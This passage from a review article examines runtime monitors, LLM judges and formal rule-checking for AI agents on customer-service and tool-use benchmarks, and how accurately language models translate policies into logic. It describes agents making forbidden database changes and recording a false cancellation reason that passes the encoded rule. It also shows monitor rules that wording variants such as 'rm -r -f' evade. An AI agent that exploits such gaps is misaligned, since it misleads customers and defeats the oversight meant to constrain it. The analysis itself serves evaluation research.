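The choice of tasks can distort a comparison as much as the choice of baseline. Reddy and colleagues' gates produced a gain of 12 points on all 50 airline tasks, but 30 points on eight tasks selected because agents tended to break the policy in them. According to *NOMOS*, FORGE raised the pass rate on six selected airline and retail tasks from 58% to 98%. FORGE's average gains on the full task sets were below 7 points.

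### Could a language-model judge do the same?

In the NeMo Guardrails test in the table above, having GPT-5.4-mini judge its own agent's calls raised conformance by about 9 points and left safe success almost unchanged. But a company could use a stronger judge than a small model at low reasoning effort.

*NOMOS* reports closer results for its formal gate and a judge that reads the whole dialogue before each change to the database. The gate records facts from tool results and the customer's messages, and checks each call against its rules in a few microseconds. The agent was Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model. Its average success on the airline tasks was 39.2% with no check, 47.6% with the gate and 47.2% with the judge. It completed 32% of the tasks in all five runs with the gate and 38% with the judge, which is not a significant difference.

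A good judge can evidently match an exact gate on task completion. Runs with the judge averaged 37.1 seconds, compared with 21.3 for the gate, and the judge's quality depended on its model. With a local model as the judge, the share of tasks completed in all five runs fell to 16%. The comparison also measures only task success, so a judge that lets more violations through could still do well.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, directly measured how often agents made forbidden changes, which means altering the database when the task called for no alteration. The study covers 2,160 runs of airline and retail tasks with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. Without a check, 11.1% of runs contained a forbidden change. Im had GPT-4.1-mini review each proposed change under three arrangements, ranging from only recording an objection to blocking the call. None significantly reduced forbidden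 changes.

In the runs that Im examined, the judge rejected valid requests because the summary it was given left out facts such as the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity. A solver would have failed with the same input, so this was not a fair test of judges in general.

Im also asked judges to assess finished runs, where missing information was a less likely explanation for their errors. Human annotators had confirmed 11 forbidden changes in a sample of 120 runs. GPT-4.1-mini passed at least 10 of the 11, even when it had the policy and the full transcript. The strongest judge, from a set that included GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of them without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs. A company that used it to block actions would therefore block a lot of legitimate business too.

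### Does a stronger model need the check?

He and colleagues' unguarded agents give a mixed picture of how conformance changes with the strength of the model.

| Model, policy in instructions only | Airline conformance | Retail conformance | Toolathlon conformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.0% | 86.0% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.0% | 90.4% | 51.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 88.6% | 55.8% |
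| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 87.7% | 55.8% |

On the airline tasks, Opus followed the rules far more often than the other models. On the retail tasks, the models' scores were close together, with Opus in the middle. On Toolathlon, Opus did no better than Haiku, a much cheaper model from the same company.

Agents that do little get inflated conformance scores, because an agent that gives up early has fewer chances to break a rule. GPT-5.4-mini completed only 31 of the 114 retail tasks and broke a rule in 8 of those (26%). Opus completed 61 and also broke a rule in 8 (13%). The violation rate among completed tasks doesn't follow model strength either, since Gemini broke a rule in only 4 of the 43 tasks it completed (9%).

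A stronger model may break fewer rules and still benefit about as much from a check, because it recovers better when the check intervenes. In Reddy and colleagues' experiment, the gates intervened in 33% of GPT-4o-mini's runs and 17% of GPT-5.2's, but the overall gains were similar (12.4 and 10.4 points). On the tasks where a gate fired, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 33.3% to 66.7%. GPT-5.2 did worse with the gates than without them on three of those tasks, so rules tuned on a weak model can obstruct a strong one.

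There is little evidence on newer models. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tests JevAct on eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and the later Opus 5.5. JevAct combines code that checks facts in the tool records with a judge model that assigns probabilities to fixed questions about the conversation. If JevAct rejects a change, the agent may revise its proposal twice, after which the next proposal goes through unchecked. On the airline tasks, JevAct sent back only about one Opus 4.6 proposal in every twelve runs (0.08 per run). The share of tasks that Opus 4.6 solved at least once in three runs rose from 84% to 92%, a difference of four tasks.

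The researchers tested Opus 5.5 only on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, in which the agent helps customers fix their phone service. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 74.6% to 82.5% for Opus 5.5 and from 39.5% to 80.7% for Opus 4.6. Much of the improvement may come from a check for remaining troubleshooting steps before the agent gives up. That check relies on the judge model's probabilities, and it makes the agent more persistent but not necessarily more compliant with norms.

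None of these experiments measures how often Opus 5.5 would break an encoded prohibition. If it broke one in 5% of airline tasks, a monitor that only blocks could raise safe success by at most 5 percentage points. The monitor might still be worth having if one of those violations were an irreversible cancellation.

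## Do the scores show compliance with the norm, or only with the encoded rules?

SOTERIA's perfect conformance, like that of Agent-C and the safety chip, follows from its design, because He and colleagues score the runs with the same formulas that the monitor enforces. The score would be 100% even if the formulas had nothing to do with the norm.

The choice of rules does affect the agents without a monitor. Write conf(A, R) for the share of tasks in which agent A breaks no rule in the set R. Adding a rule can't turn a violating run into a clean one, so for the same runs

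conf(A, R′) ≤ conf(A, R) whenever R′ contains every rule in R.

Each added rule leaves the monitored agent's score at 100% and either lowers the other agent's score or leaves it unchanged. Adding rules can therefore widen the gap but not narrow it, and whoever writes the rules partly decides how large the benefit looks.

### How the 98 rules came about

For SOTERIA, a language model drafted the rules from each benchmark's policy and tool descriptions. He et al. checked the draft and wrote missing rules by hand. They also went through each policy clause by clause to make sure the formulas covered every clause that concerns changing data and can be tested on a trace of tool calls. This produced 24 airline rules, 33 retail rules and 41 for Toolathlon. Later, while auditing the results, they corrected rules that misstated the policy and added others they had missed.

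An engineer preparing a real system should revise the rules after seeing the plans they check, but in an experiment, doing so makes the scores weaker evidence of compliance with the norm. A cleaner test would finalize the rules using one group of tasks, then measure violations on another group that the rule writers had not seen.

The final list printed in the paper still seems to depart from the policy in places. The cancellation formula allows any insured customer to cancel, but an example plan elsewhere in the paper allows this only for health or weather reasons, which is presumably what the policy says. An agent could therefore cancel an insured booking because the customer had found a cheaper flight, and conformance would stay at 100%.

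The compensation rules have a similar gap. The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One formula requires the amount to be $100 or $50 per passenger, and another requires the flight to be cancelled or delayed, but no formula links the amount to what happened to the flight. An agent that paid $100 per passenger for a delay would break no encoded rule. The paper abbreviates its formulas, so the code that He and colleagues ran may be stricter.

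Other rules are narrower than the norm. The flown-status rule requires a call to one particular tool. Suppose an agent reads the departure dates in a reservation, sees that the whole trip is next month, and cancels. The agent has verified that nobody has flown, but the score counts a violation because the agent didn't use the tool. Some violations by unguarded agents may be harmless in this way, which would make the monitor's benefit look larger than it is.

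### Whose rules are the Toolathlon rules?

The airline and retail rules are based on a company's policy. He and colleagues say they formalized policy documents for Toolathlon as well, but its 41 rules read like general good practice for each tool. For example, emails must have a subject, and an agent must list a folder before deleting a file and read a file back after writing it. It is hard to tell which of these rules an employer would insist on and which are the researchers' own idea of careful work.

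Many of the 41 rules may also have rarely applied to the tasks. Twenty-five of them cover databases, online shops, email, the code-hosting site GitHub and the server-management system Kubernetes, whereas He and colleagues chose their 43 tasks from terminal, file and document work.

Some rules test the wording of an action instead of its effect. The rule against destructive commands checks for text such as `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The command `rm -r -f` does the same thing, but the printed rule would allow it. A rule protecting live servers checks for "prod" in the server's group name, so it would protect a test group called "product-demo" and miss a live one called "main".

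Overlapping rules can also inflate the count of violations, though they don't affect conformance. In one Toolathlon run, an unguarded agent made only two tool calls, and the second, which wrote a results file, counted as three violations because two of the rules it broke require nearly the same thing, looking at existing files first.

Whether SOTERIA helped on Toolathlon depends on whether these habits count as norms. If they do, it helped, since safe success with Claude Opus 4.6 was 18.6% with SOTERIA and 11.6% for the unguarded agent. If they don't, the fair comparison is task success, which was higher without SOTERIA. The same reversal occurs with Claude Haiku 4.5.

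### What the guarantee is worth

The guarantee still holds for the rules as encoded, and people can review those rules. Each of SOTERIA's formulas comes with an English sentence, and a compliance officer could read all 24 airline rules in about an hour. Reviewers can find the insurance gap by reading the rules, which they could not do by inspecting a language model's weights. Once someone corrects the formula, the correction applies to every later cancellation, because the rules cover the whole domain, not a single task.

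Some of the improvement does not depend on the encoded rules. The benchmark's own grader measures task success without them. SOTERIA raised task success by 8 to 37 percentage points over the unguarded agent, with all four models on both sets of customer-service tasks. On the airline tasks, the average gain was 14.5 points in task success and 34 points in safe success. A little over half of the gain in safe success therefore depends on He and colleagues' judgement of what counts as a violation.

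### Do independent graders do better?

Having someone else grade the runs would make the scoring less circular, but their grader may also miss violations or be based on a different reading of the policy.

He and colleagues' example of a lenient grader involves both problems. The unguarded agent upgraded one of two reservations to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both without checking whether any of the flights had already been flown. He and colleagues call the upgrade a workaround that the policy does not permit, but the run received full credit on τ²-bench. Since the upgrade changed the database, the benchmark's expected result apparently includes it, which suggests that the benchmark's designers consider it legitimate.

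SOTERIA's printed rules don't settle whether customers may upgrade a booking and then cancel it. An agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again, ran the flown-status check and cancelled would satisfy every formula. Before anyone could score compliance, someone at the airline would have to say whether this is allowed.

Grading by comparing databases also works poorly for requests that the agent should refuse. If the reservation should stay unchanged, an agent that does nothing leaves the same database as one that checks the policy and explains the refusal. Distinguishing them requires another test, such as whether the agent told the customer something specific.

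Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, checked official graders for faults of this sort before using them as a standard for their own graders, which a language model writes for each task. For each τ²-bench task, they gave the official grader an agent's run, the same run without its last change to the database, and an empty run. They tested, among other things, whether the grader accepted a reference solution, rejected anything at all, and gave the same verdict three times. They settled conflicts by hand and kept 89 tasks, of which they scored 58 (11 airline and 47 banking).

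Graders for programming tasks have often failed too. When 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject a correct repair. Even among the 500 tasks that became SWE-bench Verified, researchers later found 26 with tests that accepted an incorrect repair. These graders check whether software works, which is usually easier to define than whether an agent treated a customer properly.

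For norms, the more useful part of *Veritas* is an experiment on unstated rules. A request for a refund doesn't mention that the agent must obtain confirmation first and report back afterwards, because these duties are in the company's policy. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the grader-writing model a library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking to search. They measured agreement with the official verdicts by Cohen's kappa:

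κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Missing verdicts counted as errors. On τ²-bench, kappa was 0.79 with the full system and 0.47 without the library, so a grader given only the task evidently misses a lot.

But more rules do not always make a better grader. When Zhang and colleagues kept the library but removed their general advice on writing checks, kappa fell to 0.25, and the model wrote more checks and rejected more correct runs. The advice included making each check as loose as possible, provided it still distinguished correct runs from incorrect ones. They ran each version only once, and most of the test runs were artificial, so the exact differences may not hold for ordinary conversations.

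The comparison is also partly circular. Zhang and colleagues treat the official verdict as correct for tasks that passed their tests. If an official grader is too lenient and they didn't notice, a generated grader loses points for correctly rejecting a bad run.

### Checking the checks with a solver

*MANTRA* (2026) describes a way to build compliance tests that relies less on a single reading of the policy. The system uses a procedural manual and a list of tools to generate two things separately. One is a formal model of the procedure, which records what each step depends on, and the other is a set of checks on the trace for a particular task. An SMT solver then looks for contradictions between the model and the checks. If it finds one, the system tries to repair the fault, and a person steps in only if the repair fails.

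Suppose a manual says that a warehouse must inspect returned goods before the shop refunds the customer. The model of the procedure requires the inspection first, but a faulty check requires the refund first. No run can satisfy both, so the solver exposes the mistake.

The solver can't detect a mistake that both versions share. If each version gets 10% of the clauses wrong and the errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1% of the clauses, often in different ways that the solver can catch. If ambiguous wording leads to the same errors in both, as many as 10% of the clauses could be wrong without the solver finding a contradiction.

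The researchers used the method to create 285 tasks in six domains, with manuals that ran to more than 50 pages. According to *MANTRA*, the resulting checks are richer and enforce stronger constraints than those in existing benchmarks, and are detailed enough to help locate where an agent went wrong. The tasks also widen the range of the customer-service evidence, most of which comes from two policies. Running the existing monitors on these tasks would be even more useful, with rules that the monitors' developers had written without seeing the checks.

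A separate test can reveal faults that an existing check misses, as an experiment on a different subject shows. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write small software tools while it worked on tasks, then ran 222 of the tools on hidden inputs. Of these, 215 failed every hidden test, although the check used during the work had flagged none of them. Reference tools written by people passed all the tests, so the tests were sound. The check had examined only the answers to the tasks, about two thirds of which were wrong anyway, and not the tools. The experiment did not involve norms, but a monitor's developers run a similar risk if they test their rules only on the tasks they had in mind when writing them.

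### Norms that leave no trace

Many things a company cares about happen in the conversation, outside the trace of tool calls.

An agent can satisfy the encoded rules while being dishonest. The shop's policy allows a customer to cancel an order only if they no longer need it or ordered it by mistake. SOTERIA's formula checks the reason that the agent enters in the cancellation tool. If the customer says that another shop is cheaper and the agent enters "no longer needed", the trace satisfies the formula even though the recorded reason is false.

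Informed consent is even harder to check. Agent-C requires the agent to record the customer's approval, but the customer may have approved because the agent described the fee incorrectly. The record of the agent's actions doesn't include tone at all, so an agent can insult a customer while issuing a refund and still pass the check.

The encoded rules also omit the rights that a permission gives customers. "Customers may cancel within 24 hours" limits when the agent may cancel, but it also entitles the customer to a cancellation. SOTERIA's airline formulas restrict what the agent does, so an agent that wrongly refuses an eligible customer still has 100% conformance, although the refusal counts as a failure under task success.

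These formulas can express exceptions. The cancellation rule has four alternatives joined by "or": a recent booking, a flight the airline cancelled, business class, or insurance. Leaving out an alternative makes the rule too strict, and stating one too broadly, as seems to have happened with insurance, makes it too lax. Traffic law has many more layers of exceptions. For example, a police officer can wave cars through a red light. The driving rules that Nukapotula and colleagues tested came from recordings of drivers, so their experiment doesn't show whether a monitor can handle legal exceptions.

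Existing systems leave out some kinds of norm. Dantas and colleagues compared seven checking systems by the problems they address. Five fully cover the order of actions. None fully covers whether an identifier the agent supplies is genuine, though Agent-C does so in part. Only one system deals with deliberate attacks. They propose that researchers report coverage, the fraction of a deployment's safety requirements that the rule language can express, along with safe success and delay. No study in their review reports all three consistently on the same tasks.

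Reporting coverage, the share of norms encoded as rules, would make the scores much easier to interpret. If a company has 40 norms and a monitor enforces 24 of them perfectly, the 100% score doesn't measure compliance with the other 16, which may include the ones customers complain about.

### What can 50 tasks show?

Suppose an independent reviewer reads 50 conversations and finds no violation of the policy. If the true violation rate is p and the conversations are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

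p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

A clean record is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8% at the 95% confidence level. The common shortcut 3/n gives 6%. The table shows how slowly this limit falls as n grows.

| Runs without a violation | Highest compatible violation rate |
|---|---|
| 50 (the airline tasks) | 5.8% |
| 114 (the retail tasks) | 2.6% |
| 207 (all SOTERIA tasks) | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
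| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At a violation rate of 5.8%, an airline with 1,000 requests a day would have 58 violations a day. These would be violations of the policy as the airline meant it, because a sound monitor prevents violations of the encoded rules by design. He and colleagues had no independent reviewer to look for violations of the intended policy.

Differences in safe success are uncertain for the same reason. In the main airline experiment with GPT-5.4-mini, SOTERIA reached 60% and AgentSpec 50%. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

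√(0.6 × 0.4/50 + 0.5 × 0.5/50) ≈ 0.099

The 10-percentage-point gap is almost exactly one standard error, and its 95% interval runs from about −9 to +29 points. Detecting a true difference of this size with 80% probability would require about 385 tasks per system.

Comparing the two systems task by task could be more precise, because both attempted the same tasks. In the best case for SOTERIA, their results differed on only five tasks, and SOTERIA succeeded on all five. If the systems were equally good, the probability of a result this one-sided in either direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, so even the best case would miss the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance.

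The confidence intervals that He et al. report for five repeated runs of the same 50 tasks measure how much the average varies on those tasks, but not how the systems would do on 50 different requests or under another airline's policy.

Agreement between studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because five of them tested monitors on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench or its successor (Kamath et al., Winston et al., Palumbo et al., Reddy et al. and He et al.). If the airline policy suits monitors unusually well, all five studies share the same bias.

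### How the systematic review rates the evidence

Dantas and colleagues have made the broadest attempt to review this research. They searched six databases in May 2026 and followed PRISMA, a reporting standard for systematic reviews. Their main search returned 71 records. They excluded 24 after reading titles and abstracts and 9 after reading full texts, which left 38. Of these, 15 had appeared only as preprints.

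They then rated nine claims on GRADE, a four-level scale from medicine (high, moderate, low and very low). They started each claim at high and lowered it one level for each of these faults: weak study design, conflicting results, narrow or artificial test conditions, and too little data. Two claims ended at moderate, and neither is about whether a check improves compliance. One is that no agent in a large benchmark scored above 60% for safety, and the other is that language models write grammatically valid temporal-logic formulas over 90% of the time.

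The other seven claims are rated very low, which means that larger studies would probably find a substantially different figure. One of them is that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance in closed domains. The rating is odd if the claim is about conformance to the encoded rules, because a sound monitor would also achieve 100% in a larger study. It would be reasonable for a claim about compliance with the norm, which the studies didn't measure.

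The evidence listed for that claim is also questionable. The review cites Agent-C and AgentSpec, but AgentSpec left violations in experiments by Kamath and colleagues and in those by He and colleagues. Dantas and colleagues did not mark the evidence down for conflicting results.

The ratings may also be too high. GRADE normally starts evidence from observational studies at low. Dantas and colleagues argue that benchmark tests deserve a higher starting point, and tell readers who disagree to lower each rating by one level. But on their scale, starting at low instead of high would lower each rating by two levels, so the two moderate claims would fall to very low.

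The review's authors report weaknesses in how its studies were selected. One person chose the studies and did not keep the individual screening records. In September 2026, three of the authors screened the results of a repeated search and agreed well (kappa 0.81). But the repeated search returned only 13 of the review's 38 studies. All three screeners would have excluded 3 of those 13, and all three accepted 11 papers that the review had left out, 10 of which were available at the time of the original search. The 38 studies are therefore a sample of the field, and counts based on them are rough.

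## How accurately do language models translate norms into formal rules?

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the field, because on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language had the correct meaning. Their figure of over 90% for temporal logic measures only whether the formulas are grammatically valid, and a valid formula can still express the wrong rule.

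### Syntax, meaning and coverage

Suppose an airline's policy reads "Before cancelling a reservation, check that nobody has flown on it, and get the customer's confirmation", and each conversation is about one reservation. A formal translation of this sentence can fail in syntax, meaning or coverage.

The formula `G(cancel → F check` has no closing bracket, so a checker can't read it. This syntax error does little harm because the checker reports it at once.

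With the bracket, G(cancel → F check) is valid but has the wrong meaning. It requires a check at the time of the cancellation or later, so an agent that cancels first and checks afterwards passes. The formula ¬cancel U check, where U means "until", is also close but wrong. It forbids cancelling before a check, but the standard "until" also requires a check to happen at some point, so an agent that only answers a question about baggage breaks the rule even though it cancels nothing.

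A weaker operator, W, removes that extra requirement. The formula ¬cancel W check expresses the first half of the sentence correctly but omits the customer's confirmation, which is a coverage failure. According to *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), language models sometimes omit part of a statement in this way. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026), a study of mathematical translation, therefore scores coverage separately from meaning and instructs its judge of meaning to ignore omissions.

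A solver can test whether two formulas are equivalent, but not whether a formula matches the norm. As *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out, only the user knows the intended meaning. To measure accuracy, researchers need either an answer key or an indirect test.

### Where the 24.8% comes from

The range in the review matches two results from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for translation into PDDL, the standard language of classical planning programs. A PDDL task has two files. The domain file lists the possible actions and each one's preconditions and effects, and the problem file describes the starting situation and the goal. In *Planetarium*, the language model receives the domain file and an English description, and writes the problem file.

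The 145,918 descriptions come from templates that the researchers wrote by hand for three domains: a robot arm that stacks blocks, a robot that carries balls between rooms, and robots that paint floor tiles. Some descriptions list every fact ("b1 is on the table"), while others give a summary, such as an instruction to turn each tower of blocks upside down. Different files can express the same problem, so a program converts each file into a graph, adds the facts that the goal implies, and tests whether the model's graph matches the correct one.

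Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% were readable and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. For about 70% of the files, a planner could therefore have returned a valid plan for the wrong problem. The 34.2% result came from Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model, after the researchers had trained it on examples from the benchmark.

Much of the failure came from a notational mistake, in which the models kept assigning types to objects even though the block and ball domains don't have types. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake, so the 24.8% figure understates how often GPT-4o got the description's meaning right.

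*Planetarium* also supplies the domain file, so it doesn't test the part of the job that matters most for norms. In PDDL, a rule such as "cancel only after a flown-status check" would normally go in that file, as a condition on the cancelling action. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a harder test in which the model has to work out the conditions and effects itself, and the resulting plan then runs in a simulator. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed below repeats *Planetarium*, so its figures still cover only 2024 models on problems about blocks, balls and tiles.

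### Translation into temporal logic

*CoT-TL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) aims to translate instructions accurately into temporal logic using a language model and only a handful of examples. For the instruction "Enter blue room via red room", a separate step labels the blue room as the destination and the red room as the path. The model then follows six worked examples to build the formula F(red_room ∧ F(blue_room)) piece by piece. The program Spot rejects any formula that it cannot parse or that no sequence of events could satisfy, and the system returns the error message to the model. If the model produces several acceptable formulas, the system chooses the most common one. Manas and colleagues report the best accuracy among comparable methods on three datasets.

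Spot's test can't detect a reversal of the rooms, because F(blue_room ∧ F(red_room)) is equally readable and satisfiable. Even the paper's opening example would be a poor translation of a norm. It turns "Move to purple room, before moving to the red room" into F(purple_room ∧ F(red_room)), which a drone can satisfy by flying to the red room, then the purple room, then the red room again. This hardly matters for a delivery route, but if the purple room were for decontamination, the formula would allow the drone to enter the red room before it had been decontaminated.

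Newer systems score much higher. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) has several generators translate the same sentence, converts their formulas into automata, and uses the differences in meaning to steer the generators towards a single answer. It reached 96.4% and 100% on its two strictest test sets, but the researchers had first removed 48.43% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. Removing faulty answer keys is reasonable, but company policies also contain ambiguous sentences, and a company can't leave those out when it encodes its policy.

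When the researchers turned to driving law, the main limitation was the system's vocabulary. A formula can only combine the basic statements the system provides, such as "the light is red". Without a statement such as "an emergency vehicle is approaching", no translator can encode the duty to give way to emergency vehicles, however well it understands the law.

### Translating there and back

Without a correct formula to compare against, researchers can still test whether a translation is stable. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) does this for the Texas transportation code and the Texas parks and wildlife code. A language model translates a provision into a formula, translates the formula back into English, and then translates that English into a second formula. Z3 checks for any situation in which the two formulas differ.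 If none exists, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, the system tries to find and repair the faulty step.

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applied the same kind of test to 144 requirements. The two formulas agreed for 135 of them (93.75%), and for all 144 after one round of repair. The researchers also deliberately altered values in a set of 64 requirements. The solver detected 62 of the 64 altered values, so the method is fairly sensitive to small differences.

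A stable translation can still be wrong. Suppose a policy says that bags of up to 23 kilograms are free, and the model writes weight < 23. Translated back into English, this becomes "bags under 23 kilograms are free", which is then formalized as weight < 23 again. The solver finds no difference between the two formulas, and the airline wrongly charges for a bag of exactly 23 kilograms.

### What Amazon's 99% counts

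*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, first published in November 2025) describes Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), a commercial system at Amazon that tests a chatbot's answers about a company's policy. A language model translates the policy once, in sections, into rules for an SMT solver. Experts can then correct the rules.

When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises P and a conclusion C. "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise that the visitor has $50 or more and the conclusion that entry is allowed. The solver compares the translations by meaning instead of wording. A translation's confidence is the share of the three that imply "if P, then C" without contradicting P. By default, ARc returns the answer as ambiguous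 unless all three agree. When they agree, the solver approves the answer only if the policy rules and P together imply C.

The solver is useful when the reasoning is intricate. In the paper's example, a senior with $35.40 asks to visit a park in the low season. The chatbot says no because the ordinary senior price is $35.75, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted that answer. The solver found that the senior can afford the visit by buying discounted credit, which the policy also allows. Buying the credit reduces the senior discount but still lowers the total to $35.34.

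ARc's headline figure is a "soundness" above 99%, which has a special meaning here:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

The test ran each of 563 question-answer pairs three times, using policy rules that no human had corrected. ARc wrongly approved an answer in 10 of these 1,689 decisions, for a score of 99.4%. As with conformance, a system that approved nothing would score 100%, so the table also gives the number of correct approvals, out of 1,131 answers that should have been approved.

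| Method | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | "Soundness" | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 7.3% |

ARc withheld approval from 962 (85%) of the correct answers. The results table combines the answers that ARc classified as ambiguous, those it could not express in the policy's vocabulary, and those it classified as wrong or unproven. Requiring agreement removed 17 wrong approvals and 148 correct ones. ARc's approvals were only slightly more reliable than the thinking judge's, a difference well within chance, and the judge approved almost four times as many correct answers.

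An and colleagues argue that a company with thousands of conversations a day mainly wants few wrong approvals per request, and that a withheld approval only means the chatbot revises its answer or a human takes over. That is a fair defence of the measure for their customers, but the 99.4% doesn't measure how many of the policy rules ARc translated correctly, and the paper doesn't report that share. The three-way comparison doesn't check those rules, because ARc translates the policy only once. If that translation omits a condition, three correct translations of the answer will still agree, and the solver will approve an answer that ignores the condition.

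In a small case study on Ryanair's refund policy, ARc approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 incorrect ones before humans reviewed and corrected the translated rules. After several hours of review, it approved 20 correct answers and no incorrect ones, though with only 18 incorrect answers, this result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 15%. The policy says early on that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and much later it lists exceptions, such as passengers who were denied boarding. In a typical fault, the automatic translation turned both passages into absolute rules that contradict each other.

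### Translating the plan as well

Verifying a plan with a model checker may require translating both the requirement and the plan into formal terms. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues at J.P. Morgan (2025) tested a language model on both translations. They used planning problems from PlanBench, an established benchmark, each with a proposed plan that was valid or invalid. The language model turned the English description and the plan into a map of states and transitions, and the goal into a temporal-logic formula. The model checker NuSMV then tested whether the plan reached the goal.

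NuSMV couldn't read GPT-5's output in 6.87% of cases, so those cases ended without a verdict. In the rest, 95.89% of the verdicts were right. Counting the unreadable cases as failures lowers the share to about 89%. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives only 34%, because more than a third of its output was unreadable and only slightly more than half of the remaining verdicts were right.

GPT-5 did better without formal checking. It was right 99.59% of the time when asked directly whether each plan was valid, and it took about a third as long. Translation gave it more chances to make mistakes on problems it could already solve. Ramani and colleagues set GPT-5 to low reasoning effort in both conditions, so the loss might be smaller with more effort, but its direct judgements were so accurate that a checker could add almost nothing.

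A correct verdict doesn't prove that the translation was correct either. Some of the formal models GPT-5 wrote passed verification without fully reflecting the original plan, and Ramani and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened. If GPT-5 drops a block from both the plan and the goal when translating them, NuSMV will still find that the plan reaches the goal. The paper tests only requirements to reach a goal, not prohibitions.

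### What happens with 24 rules?

A policy needs many translations, and small error rates add up. If a language model translates each of n rules correctly with probability p, and the errors are independent, the probability that the whole set is correct is pⁿ. For the 24 airline rules that He and colleagues wrote, with p = 0.95, this is

0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29

The table also gives the result for the 98 rules in their three benchmarks together.

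| Accuracy per rule | All 24 rules correct | All 98 rules correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 29% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 79% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 91% |

Assuming that errors are independent is too pessimistic, because they tend to cluster. Suppose that 80% of policies are clearly written and a model gets 99% of their rules right, while 20% are confusing and it gets only 79% right. Average accuracy is still 95%, but the chance of a flawless set of 24 rules rises from 29% to about 63%. The average number of wrong rules per set stays at 1.2, but the errors are concentrated in fewer policies.

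Some errors, such as a missing exception to a prohibition, only make the checker too strict. If half of all errors are of this kind, each rule is too lax with probability 0.025, and the chance that none of the 24 rules is too lax is 0.975²⁴, or about 54%. Strict errors are also easier to discover because someone complains about them, while a customer who benefits from a missing prohibition does not.

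Review can remove many of the remaining errors. A reviewer who catches four out of five errors raises the accuracy per rule from 95% to 99%, and the chance of a correct set from 29% to 79%. Long policies are harder to review. Amazon's program turned one 274-page document into 1,467 rules. At 95% accuracy, about 73 of them would be wrong, and about 15 would still be wrong after the same review. At that size a company would also need automatic tests, such as a search for contradictory rules, which would have found the conflict in the Ryanair policy. That search can't find a clause that nobody encoded, so someone still has to mark which rule covers each sentence of the document.

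## Do the gains last when a language model writes the rules?

Most of the gains in customer service came from rules that an expert wrote or corrected. Company policies change often, and few companies employ anyone who writes first-order logic, so formal checking would be far more useful if a language model could write the rules instead. A direct test of whether it can is to run the same agent once with the expert's rules and once with the model's, and compare the results. Counting the model's wrong formulas isn't enough, because wrong rules differ widely in how often they affect customers.

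Kamath and colleagues made this comparison with their monitor, Agent-C. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules from the shop's policy and a description of the tools, and Agent-C enforced them on Qwen3-8B in the ordinary retail tasks of τ-bench. Conformance was 100% and safe success was 42.11%, the same as with the expert's rules. Without a monitor, the same agent's conformance was 23.5% and its safe success was 11.3%.

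### What identical scores can hide

The 100% conformance score may mean very little. Kamath and colleagues measured conformance by analysing the trace after each run, but in describing this test they don't specify whether they used the expert's rules or Claude's. If they used Claude's, the design would guarantee a score of 100% even if the rules were very poor.

Safe success is better evidence because it also depends on the benchmark's own grader. If Claude's rules had blocked many legitimate calls, the agent would have completed fewer tasks. The rules were evidently not much stricter than the expert's, but they may have been laxer, since a lax rule causes no visible harm when every customer is honest.

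Kamath and colleagues print one pair of rules side by side, for the tool that opens a customer's record. The expert's rule requires an earlier search that found this same customer. Simplified, it is:

∀t. callₜ = OpenRecord(u) ⇒ ∃t′ < t. callₜ′ = FindCustomer ∧ resultₜ′ = u

The corresponding part of Claude's rule, as printed, requires only that the search found somebody:

∀t. callₜ = OpenRecord(u) ⇒ ∃t′ < t. callₜ′ = FindCustomer ∧ resultₜ′ ≠ error

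If a customer identifies herself truthfully and then asks about another customer's account, the expert's rule stops the agent from opening the other record. Claude's rule allows it unless another rule in the full set prevents it. Kamath and colleagues describe both versions as correct.

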